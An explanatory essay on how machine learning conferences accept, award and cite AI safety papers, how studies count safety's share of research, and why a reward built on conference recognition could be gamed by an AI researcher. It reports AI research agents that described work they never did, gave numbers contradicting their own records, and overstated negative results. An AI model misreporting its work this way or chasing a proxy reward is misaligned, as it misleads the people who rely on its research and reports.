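# How machine learning conferences recognize AI safety research, and what a reward built on that recognition would teach an AI researcher

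## What recognition means at machine learning conferences, and why it might train an AI researcher

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences instead of in journals. The three most prestigious general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three are annual and very large. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track that year received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, a little under a quarter.

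A small but fast-growing share of the papers these conferences accept is about AI safety. Some of these papers win awards, and some attract many citations. A paper's recognition consists of its acceptance, awards and citations. Recognition has always shaped careers, and it may soon be used to train AI systems too. These systems have begun to do research, and anyone who wants to train one to do safety research needs a way to score its work. The record of what conferences accepted and what researchers cited is an obvious candidate.

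### From preprint to citation

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS in 2026 will often first post a preprint, a public version with their names on it, on a site such as arXiv. The NeurIPS main-track handbook permits this, although aggressively advertising a paper under review may break the rules. Other researchers can read and cite the preprint, so the paper's citation count can start to climb before the conference has reviewed it or decided whether to accept it.

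The submitted version is anonymous, and its main text is limited to nine pages. Authors must choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Negative Results, or Concept & Feasibility, which is for high-risk ideas with preliminary results. The choice is final and affects how reviewers should interpret the review form.

Reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have submitted papers in the same round. They bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organizers assign papers partly on that basis. Reviewers see the anonymous paper and may ignore its supplementary material. They rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. They must not try to find out who the authors are, but a reviewer who has come across the preprint may still review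 the paper, and so may know who wrote it. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use an approved language model on some papers and no language model on the others.

The reviews go to an area chair, a researcher who handles a batch of papers, where possible from one subject area. The area chair writes a first assessment of what would change the outcome. The authors then reply in writing and can report new results, but they cannot revise the paper. After discussing the paper with the reviewers, the area chair makes a decision with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The program chairs, who run the whole process, handle the difficult cases. An area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers, with a justification as thorough as a full review.

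ICLR relied heavily on this discretion in 2026. Midway through the discussion period, someone scraped and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. According to ICLR's retrospective, the organizers reset every score to what it had been before the authors replied, assigned each paper a new area chair, and asked the new chair to infer how the discussion would have ended.

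Even in a normal year, the decisions are noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Both figures can be true because the conference accepts a small share of papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and they disagree about 25, then roughly half of the papers each committee accepts are ones the other rejected.

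Conferences differ in what they make public after review. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of a rejected paper only if its authors opt in. ICLR de-anonymizes every paper when review ends. It therefore leaves a record of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which matters to anyone who wants to learn the difference between them.

Very few accepted papers win an award. ICLR (2026) chose three outstanding papers from the more than 5,300 it accepted that year. Its award committee works after the list of accepted papers is public, so members can know who wrote each paper. One member suggested hiding the names, but the committee judged this difficult to enforce. ICLR also gives a Test of Time award for lasting influence, and for the 2026 award its program chairs picked two papers from 2016.

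Anyone who writes a later paper can cite an earlier one, and can see everything the review process hid from reviewers: the authors' names, their institutions, the venue, any award, and how often others have already cited the work. They may cite a paper because they built on it, needed a comparison, or think it is wrong. A citation count therefore reflects both how useful a paper is and how visible it is, while a review score records what one assigned reader thought of an anonymous paper over a few weeks.

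### Safety, alignment and conceptual work

Safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on preventing serious harm from them. It is not always clear which papers fit this definition. In 2025 ICML gave one of its two outstanding position paper awards to "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" by Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the ICML2025 award winners* (2025). (A position paper argues for a view about the field.) Someone who searches titles for the word "safety" will count it as a safety paper, but someone who has in mind only AI systems that deceive their operators or help to build weapons will probably leave it out. Every study that measures the field has to decide which papers to count, and different studies use different criteria.

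Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One problem it studies is weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a stronger model using only the guidance of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In 2026 Wen and colleagues had a group of AI agents work on this problem in parallel. According to Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the agents outperformed a limited human comparison. The agents could make progress because a program can compute a numerical score for the strong model's performance after training.

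Much alignment work yields no such number. This includes conceptual work, whose main result is an argument, a definition, a formal framework or a theorem. A recent example, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann's "The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit," won an outstanding position paper award at ICML 2026 (SODA Lab, *Paper Alert*, 2026). In the abstract on ICML's awards page, Ball and Hackemann argue that developers built alignment techniques to stop models from producing harmful output, but malicious actors can use the same techniques for censorship and manipulation. They support this by matching current techniques to possible and actual cases of misuse. Readers have to weigh the argument, because no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, could settle whether Ball and Hackemann are right to worry.

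These conferences split conceptual work across several categories and tracks. NeurIPS (2026) published a list of example papers to help authors choose where to submit. It puts a proof that several standards of fairness cannot all hold at once under Negative Results, and a paper that offers a new definition of fairness in the separate track for evaluations and datasets. Arguments about the direction of the field go to the position paper track, where NeurIPS accepts "arguments from reasoning" as support.

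NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize a theory paper for lacking experiments, but it sets a high bar for both significance and originality in Concept & Feasibility papers. Reviewers use the same form for every type of paper. The descriptions of five of the form's six overall scores mention the strength of a paper's evaluation, and "limited evaluation" is its example of a reason to reject. A reviewer who skips the supplementary guidance could easily penalize a paper for lacking experiments it didn't need.

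### Why recognition is a tempting reward

AI developers teach models many of their skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a grader that can score many attempts quickly and is hard to fool. For code, a developer can run the program against a set of tests. For mathematics, software such as Lean can check a formal proof step by step. Nobody has an equivalent check for the claim that a training method will keep a much more capable future system honest, because that system does not exist yet and good behavior in today's tests may not carry over to it.

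In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They write that most evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks where success is easy to check, and that progress on those tasks has been rapid.

Their main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-authored. The team gave the central research question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an AI agent that was built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had no access to the original paper. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits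 for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

They rejected both. The personas paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault they met, but their judgment failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

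Two papers make a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A further run with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Other teams have since found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on 135 follow-up papers that nine leading agents wrote on open problems from US national laboratories. None met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper, and the best attempt reached 15% of the human method's gain. Because that task had a perfectly measurable target,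 the lack of a grader cannot fully explain these failures. Inventing something new also appears to be hard for these systems.

Still, Kirgis and colleagues note that a verifier able to judge the quality of AI research reliably could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, the AI agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But both papers deserved rejection, so the result cannot distinguish a reviewer with good judgment from one that rejects everything.

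Conference records seem to fill this gap because they contain many expert opinions on work that no program can grade. ICLR 2026 alone produced 13,763 decisions to accept or reject and 76,139 reviews. A developer could train a reward model on these records to predict how reviewers would judge a paper, then use its predictions to score an AI researcher's output at any hour and at almost no cost. Citations are a similar signal, and researchers have already begun to train models on them.

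Any score of this sort is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in during training for the quality people want. A call center manager, for example, may want customers' problems solved, find that hard to measure, and pay staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour instead. For a while the number tracks good service reasonably well. Then the staff learn to hurry difficult callers off the line, and the number rises while the service gets worse. A recognition reward, built from acceptance, review scores or citations, carries the same risk. Welleck's agents already produce papers that look like real follow-ups, and a reward based on how a paper looks would give them more practice at producing these.

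### How much recognition, and for which work

Whether a reward based on recognition would push an AI researcher in a useful direction depends on how much recognition conferences give safety work overall, compared with the rest of machine learning, and on how they divide that recognition among different kinds of safety work.

A conference can accept safety papers at the same rate as other papers and still teach an AI system to favor one kind of safety paper. Suppose it receives 200 safety papers and accepts 50, and it also accepts a quarter of all other papers. By that measure it treats safety fairly. But suppose half of the 200 report a benchmark score and half are conceptual, and the conference accepts 40 of the benchmark papers and 10 of the conceptual ones. An AI system that learned from these decisions would find that a benchmark paper is four times as likely to be accepted, and it would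 write benchmark papers whether or not the most important open problems had benchmarks.

How well safety papers fare overall matters most if the AI system can choose its own subject. If they fared worse than other papers, a system seeking recognition would drift away from safety research. A developer can prevent that by assigning it only alignment problems. A general penalty on safety papers would then lower all of its scores alike without changing which paper scores best. But the system would still learn which alignment problems and methods earn the most recognition, and there is some reason to expect recognition to be uneven within safety research. In its instructions to area chairs, NeurIPS acknowledges that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", to the advantage of papers on more mainstream approaches.

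## Counting safety papers and measuring their share

The simplest way to see how much room conferences give to safety research is to measure its share, the number of safety papers divided by the number of all papers in the same set. This requires defining safety research, choosing the set of papers, sorting them and checking the sorting. Published shares range from about 2% to more than 8%, mostly because of differences in the definition, the set of papers and the years covered.

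The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks English-language AI research of all kinds. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. A separate team sorted all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main ML conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) from 2019 up to ICML 2026, and found that safety made up 4.2% of the whole set and 8.3% of the latest year. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

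### Choosing a definition

ETO counts research as AI safety research if it helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes work on alignment, monitoring of AI systems, unwanted bias, explainability, and robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its input is unusual or malicious. A paper about stickers that make a car's camera misread a stop sign would count, as would one about a credit-scoring program that discriminates by race.

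The same definition excludes research agendas and arguments about what fairness means. It also excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilize governments, because ETO wants a direct link to the behavior of a deployed system. Under ETO's rules, an article is also less likely to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for later work. Much conceptual work fits that description, so if such work belongs in safety research, the total of 45,000 probably misses some of it.

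Silva and Oduro define safety research much more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from the field's research agendas and from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which set out the dangers that would make a company add safeguards. They chose it to criticize it, arguing that safety research ignores harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mention race and none names a Black community. Part of that result follows from the definition, because their rules put most papers on social bias in language models in a separate ethics class. They acknowledge this and add a test that does not depend on the classes. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

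Under these rules, the stop-sign paper counts as reliability research and the credit-scoring paper as ethics. A paper about tricking a chatbot into giving harmful instructions counts as safety, as does a paper that looks inside a small, artificial model to learn how models reason in general.

The three-conference count sorts papers in much the same way. Its four classes are safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general work on capabilities.

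The list of safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for work on safety or ethics. Their definition of safety, like the one behind the 45,000 figure, includes robustness in general. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own list by title. The two pairs mostly agreed about ethics. Of the papers that one pair classed as ethics, the other pair classed 81% the same way. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's screen classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Some of the papers in the general machine learning group use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

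Two counts can produce nearly the same overall share of safety papers even when they cover largely different papers. Papers that matched only safety keywords made up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's collection, and safety papers made up 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's.

### Sorting the papers

Tens of thousands of papers are too many for anyone to read, so all of these researchers used software, and nearly all of it worked from titles and abstracts.

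ETO's *Documentation* describes how its staff trained a classifier to identify safety research. They first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which checked for particular words, venues or years, and applied them to the marked articles and to 15,000 unmarked ones. Together, the rules gave every article a rough label. The staff trained a statistical model on these labels and ran it on all the articles that another model had already tagged as AI research.

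Keyword searches can pick up unrelated papers, because a word like "alignment" can mean giving an AI system the right goals or lining up two medical images. Roytburg and Miller tested their list of safety keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers. It caught 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the non-safety papers. The 91% is inflated, because they drew the test papers from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. To filter out the unrelated papers, they gave every paper that passed the keyword search to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cut the list from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

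The other two counts don't use keywords. For the three-conference count, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, classified every paper into one of the four classes based on its title and abstract. It also assigned each safety paper a subdomain and scored how central safety was to the paper.

Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages to save money. A newer DeepSeek model first screened all 69,290 papers, with instructions to keep a paper as safety or ethics whenever it was unsure. It kept 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics. A later version of the model then read only these papers, using a much longer prompt with worked examples of difficult cases, and rated whether the concern was a side note, one of the paper's main goals or its primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics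 papers. The two stages cost about a fifth as much as using the long prompt on every paper.

The second reading could remove a paper that the screen had wrongly kept, but nothing could bring back a paper that the screen had wrongly dropped. The second reading could also record that a paper was in the wrong class, but could not move it.

### Checking the labels

Two researchers independently applied ETO's definition to 256 articles and agreed on 75% of them. No classifier can be much more exact than the definition behind it, so this disagreement limits how precisely one can identify safety papers.

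The documentation reports that the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, which means that about 73 of every 100 articles it labelled as safety research deserved the label. Its recall was 79.8%, which means that it found about 80 of every 100 real safety articles. If both rates held across all AI research, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles counted would be real safety research, and the true total, including those the classifier missed, would be about 41,000. This is less than a tenth below the original count, even though more than a quarter of the articles counted would be wrong, because the missed articles offset most of the wrongly included ones. The correction is rough because staff had picked the hand-labelled articles partly from conferences and workshops concerned with safety, and precision usually changes when a classifier is used on a collection where safety research is rarer.

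Silva and Oduro had no large set of human labels, so they compared DeepSeek with a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4. They ran Gemma with the same prompts on samples of 400 papers for the screen and 454 for the second reading, then weighted the results to represent the whole collection. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper at the screen, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper.

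The 85% is less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek passed 77% of the papers at this stage, and when one answer is so common, two models will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. For this decision kappa was 0.46 (margin of error 0.30 to 0.61), which is moderate agreement on the usual scale.

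Given the published agreement of 85% and kappa of 0.46, Gemma must have passed about 91% of the papers. Two models that passed papers at random, at rates of 77% and 91%, would both pass 70% of them and both reject 2%, so they would agree on 72%. The real models' agreement was 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 28, and 13 divided by 28 is 0.46.

Almost all of the disagreements were therefore over papers that Gemma would have kept and DeepSeek rejected, about 14 of every 100 papers screened. Silva and Oduro also report a second measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement more reliably when one answer dominates. It was 0.79. Both numbers are correct, because the models rarely disagreed overall but did not agree well about which papers to reject, and this stage is meant to reject papers.

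One of the two researchers then read the 34 papers in the sample on which the models had disagreed about this decision, and agreed with DeepSeek on 29. This is decent evidence for DeepSeek, the stricter model, but it is limited because the researcher applied a codebook the pair had written and saw only titles and abstracts. Reading only the disagreements also could not reveal papers that both models got wrong. Using Gemma's classifications for this decision would have made the combined total of safety and ethics papers nearly a fifth larger.

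The team behind the three-conference count revised its prompt until the labels seemed fair by its own criteria. It published the prompt and the model's reasoning for each paper so others can check for mistakes, but did not report an agreement figure.

The two counts give similar results. The three-conference count puts safety's share at 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025, while Silva and Oduro found 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4%. This agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because both used DeepSeek models, and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer substantially more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

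Suppose DeepSeek's models tend to classify any paper about attacks on a language model as safety research, even when its real subject is ordinary computer security. Both counts would then be too high by a similar amount, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Both counts also used only the title and abstract, and their four classes have almost the same names. Gemma provides a more independent check, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that accurate models in general tend to share errors. In a stronger test, several people would label a random sample of papers without seeing any model's answer, and the sample would include plenty of papers that the models had rejected.

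### Choosing a denominator

The 2% figure is a share of a large and varied literature. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the public site that carries these figures, explains that the site covers journal, conference and preprint articles from every field that uses AI, as long as the title or abstract is in English. Medicine alone accounts for nearly 200,000 articles between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of the total, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The total therefore includes work that would not be expected to address AI safety, such as a hospital study that uses AI to read X-rays.

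The site now covers 2019 to 2024, and its country tables imply that about 3% of AI articles from those years were about safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. For AI research as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese author, or 25%, so the total is about 1.8 million.

Some of the increase from 2% to 3% is probably real. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at only about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, so the figure has risen with every release. But the underlying data also changed. The release for 2018 to 2023 had about 13,500 safety articles with an American author (30% of 45,000). The newer release has fewer, even though it replaces an early year with a much busier one. ETO had improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two releases, so differences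 between them reflect the change in method as well as the change in period.

Conferences publish lists of the papers they accept, so their denominators are much more reliable. Silva and Oduro's figures for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR add up to the same totals as the three-conference count for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and to one paper fewer for 2024. The totals differ by 298 papers in 2021 and by 70 in 2025, but neither difference would change that year's share by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

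Measuring safety's share of conference papers still requires choosing which papers to count. Besides the three main ML conferences, Silva and Oduro include the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on AI ethics. They leave out workshops and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so a new benchmark for testing chatbots' safety may not appear in their figures even if NeurIPS accepted it. Both conference counts also miss preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Because both counts include only accepted papers, a rising share could mean that researchers submitted more safety papers or that reviewers judged them more favorably.

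### Computing the share

The three-conference count gives these yearly figures. The row for 2026 covers only ICLR and ICML.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
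| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, partly because the conferences grew. Two of them accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as all three had in 2019. Safety's share of accepted papers rose 25-fold, and multiplying the two increases gives the roughly 111-fold total. Only the increase in share shows that safety grew relative to other subjects.

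Even that number depends on just nine papers from 2019. If the model had missed three safety papers that year, the rise in share would be about 19-fold. If it had wrongly included three, the rise would be nearly 38-fold. The change from 2023 to 2025 is more reliable, since both years include all three conferences and the 2023 count is 101 papers. The number of safety papers grew 7.4-fold over that period, with conference growth accounting for a factor of 1.9 and the rise in share for a factor of 4.

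The 2026 count of 999 safety papers does not include NeurIPS. If NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them are about safety, it will add about 440. Leaving it out probably has little effect on the share of papers that are about safety, because the team found similar shares at all three conferences.

Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. They describe this as a 38-fold increase in papers and a 13-fold increase in share. They also checked whether the rise depended on the second reading, and found that the share before it was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. This supports their conclusion that safety gained about six percentage points. It supports the 13-fold increase much less well, because the confirmed share in 2020 was only 0.5%, and the extra points raise it to roughly 2%. Before the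 second reading, the share rose from that 2% to roughly 8%, a fourfold increase.

By this count, safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. The 69-paper gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the labels, and changing a rule, such as the one for privacy research, could close or widen it. Safety's lead is much clearer without the three ethics conferences. The other seven accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers that year.

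The figures of 2% and 8% differ mainly because they cover different years. From 2019 to 2024, the period of the newer worldwide data, the three main ML conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. The estimate for all AI research over the same period is about 3%. The conference share is lower, as one would expect from a definition that excludes most work on robustness, explainability and bias. The 8.3% is higher because it covers only 2026, after two more years of growth that the worldwide data do not yet include.

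### Who writes the papers

The three-conference team tested whether organizations that exist mainly to do or fund AI safety research account for most of the safety papers. The team searched the papers' full text for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, then used a language model to check whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

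In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to someone on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve (16%) had one. The listed groups produce more papers every year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth.

The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and it could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers. Neither gap is large enough to change the overall result. Even if all 45 papers had a connection, the proportion would still be under a fifth. The list is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a university group that took up safety research in 2025 counts as an outsider if nobody added it. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect how quickly new institutions are entering the field.

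The ranking of organizations depends on how papers are credited. If each paper counts only for the group that led it, MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, leads with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The team admits that it applied a looser standard to non-corporate groups, which helped Mila. If a paper counts for every organization with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Funding is more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

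American authors contributed to 21% of AI safety articles worldwide between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese authors to 12%, according to ETO. Based on ETO's totals for each country's AI research, safety makes up about 4.5% of American articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure may be inaccurate for the country as a whole because the data leave out articles published only in Chinese.

Safety researchers also tend to write with one another. Roytburg and Miller built a network from the authors in their collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. They labelled each remaining author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in that person's papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

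They also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people. They found that 58% of the shortest co-author chains connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passed through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels as a control, the same 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific co-authors, who would be important links between almost any two groups.

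Indirect contact between the fields is also limited, but the divide between them explains only part of that. In pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be within five steps of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher.

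## Comparing acceptance rates and awards

Safety's share of the papers accepted at the three main ML conferences could have risen from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 because researchers submitted more safety papers, even if each paper's chance of acceptance stayed the same. If a conference receives 10,000 papers, 500 of them about safety, and accepts a quarter of the safety papers and a quarter of the rest, then 125 of its 2,500 accepted papers are about safety, or 5%. If it receives 20,000 papers the next year, 1,600 of them about safety, and accepts the same fraction of each, then 400 of its 5,000 accepted papers are about safety, or 8%.

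A simple identity separates the two effects:

safety's acceptance rate ÷ overall acceptance rate = safety's share of accepted papers ÷ safety's share of submissions

Both sides equal (accepted safety papers × all submissions) ÷ (submitted safety papers × all accepted papers). A result of 1 means safety papers are accepted as often as papers in general, and 1.2 means they are accepted 20% more often. For the imaginary conference, the result is 1 in both years.

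Counts of accepted papers show only what share of accepted papers are about safety, so comparing acceptance rates also requires the share of submissions that are about safety. Both shares must use the same definition of safety, cover the same conference and year, and treat withdrawn papers the same way.

### Deciding which submissions count

ICLR reported an acceptance rate of 27.4% for 2026, or 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organizers rejected 779 for breaking the rules. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the acceptance rate was 38.9%.

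Other counts fall in between or slightly below. Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, starts from every submission on record. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) leaves out papers that disappeared before three reviewers had assessed them.

| Count | Submissions included | Number | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
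| Paper Copilot | All on record | 19,814 | 27.0% |
| ICLR | Valid submissions | 19,525 | 27.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Papers with at least three reviews | 18,790 | 28.5% |
| Decisions only | Accepted or rejected papers | 13,763 | 38.9% |

The last rate is so much higher because authors tend to withdraw weak papers. In Paper Copilot's records for 2026, reviewers gave accepted papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, rejected papers 4.0 and withdrawn papers 3.4. Many authors evidently withdrew after seeing poor reviews, so a rate that excludes their papers overstates a submission's chance of acceptance.

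Mixing the two kinds of rate can make a fall in acceptance look like a rise. In 2025 ICLR accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions, or 31.9%. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) counts only the 3,704 acceptances and 4,925 rejections, which gives 42.9%. Comparing the 31.9% for 2025 with the 38.9% for 2026 suggests that acceptance rose by seven points, but if the same measure is used for both years, whichever it is, acceptance fell by at least four points.

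The same mistake can create a gap between research areas. Suppose two areas each have 1,000 submissions and 280 acceptances, but authors withdraw 200 papers in one area and 400 in the other. Among papers with a decision, the acceptance rates are 35% and 47%. The second area looks much easier to get into only because its authors withdraw more papers.

### ICLR's area for alignment and safety

ICLR is the best place to compare acceptance rates because it makes rejected and withdrawn papers public. Authors must assign each submission to one primary area, and one of the choices is "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". According to forum user root's *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, this area drew 1,512 of the 19,658 submissions to ICLR 2026 (7.7%), making it the fourth largest.

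Dividing safety's 8.3% share of accepted papers by this 7.7% gives 1.08, but this doesn't show that safety papers have an 8% advantage, because the two percentages count different sets of papers. The 8.3% comes from the three-conference count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. For 2026 that count covers both ICLR and ICML, and a language model decided which papers belonged. The 7.7% covers ICLR alone, and authors chose the area for their own papers. That area includes fairness and privacy papers that the model would mostly put in other classes. It also misses safety papers filed elsewhere, for instance under interpretability, which has its own area with 689 submissions.

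The division could be misleading. Suppose ICLR chose papers by lottery and the model would have labelled 8.3% of all submissions as safety. About 8.3% of the accepted papers would then be safety papers too, and dividing by 7.7% would still give 1.08, even though the lottery didn't favor safety papers.

A fair comparison uses the authors' labels for both submissions and acceptances. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests an AI reviewer, reports acceptance rates calculated this way for earlier years. In 2024 ICLR accepted 30% of papers in what was then the societal considerations area, compared with 31% of all papers. In 2023 it accepted 25%, compared with 32%. Withdrawn papers count as rejected in both years. Dividing the area's rate by the overall rate gives 0.96 for 2024 and 0.78 for 2023.

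The gap in 2024 is too small to mean much. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counts 535 papers in the area that year, and with that many, chance alone could easily move the acceptance rate by four points in either direction. The seven-point gap in 2023 is harder to dismiss, because chance would rarely produce it in an area with more than about 150 submissions. The area would have had over 350 that year if it drew the same share of papers as in 2024.

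Xu and colleagues describe 2024 more negatively, naming the societal area as one of the three with the most extreme disadvantages. That is hard to reconcile with an acceptance rate only a percentage point below average. They also warn that unclear definitions of these areas may explain part of the result.

There is no sound published acceptance rate for the area in 2025 or 2026, but public records allow a rough estimate for the two years together. ICLR accepted 9,054 papers in those years, including 755 whose authors had chosen this area. If the area's 1,512 submissions in 2026 were accepted at the overall rate of about 27%, they would account for 408 of the 755, leaving 347 for 2025. ICLR accepted nearly 32% of all papers in 2025, and the area would have matched that rate if it had received about 1,090 submissions.

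The area probably received fewer than 1,090 submissions in 2025. That number would have been 9.3% of the year's total, while the area drew 7.3% of submissions in 2024 and 7.7% in 2026. If its share in 2025 was 7.5%, it received about 875 papers. At the overall acceptance rates, ICLR would then have accepted about 685 of the area's papers over the two years, but it accepted 755, a tenth more. This suggests that the area's papers now do slightly better than average, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a guess about the area's share in 2025 and because the area's name did not include "alignment" in 2024.

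Anyone with access to OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's submissions, could replace this estimate with a real figure:

1. Download every submission for each year, including withdrawn papers, with its primary area and its final status.
2. Divide the area's acceptances by its submissions, and compare the result with the same rate for the whole conference.
3. To measure safety research itself, give a classifier the title and abstract of every submission, without the decision, and repeat the calculation with its labels.

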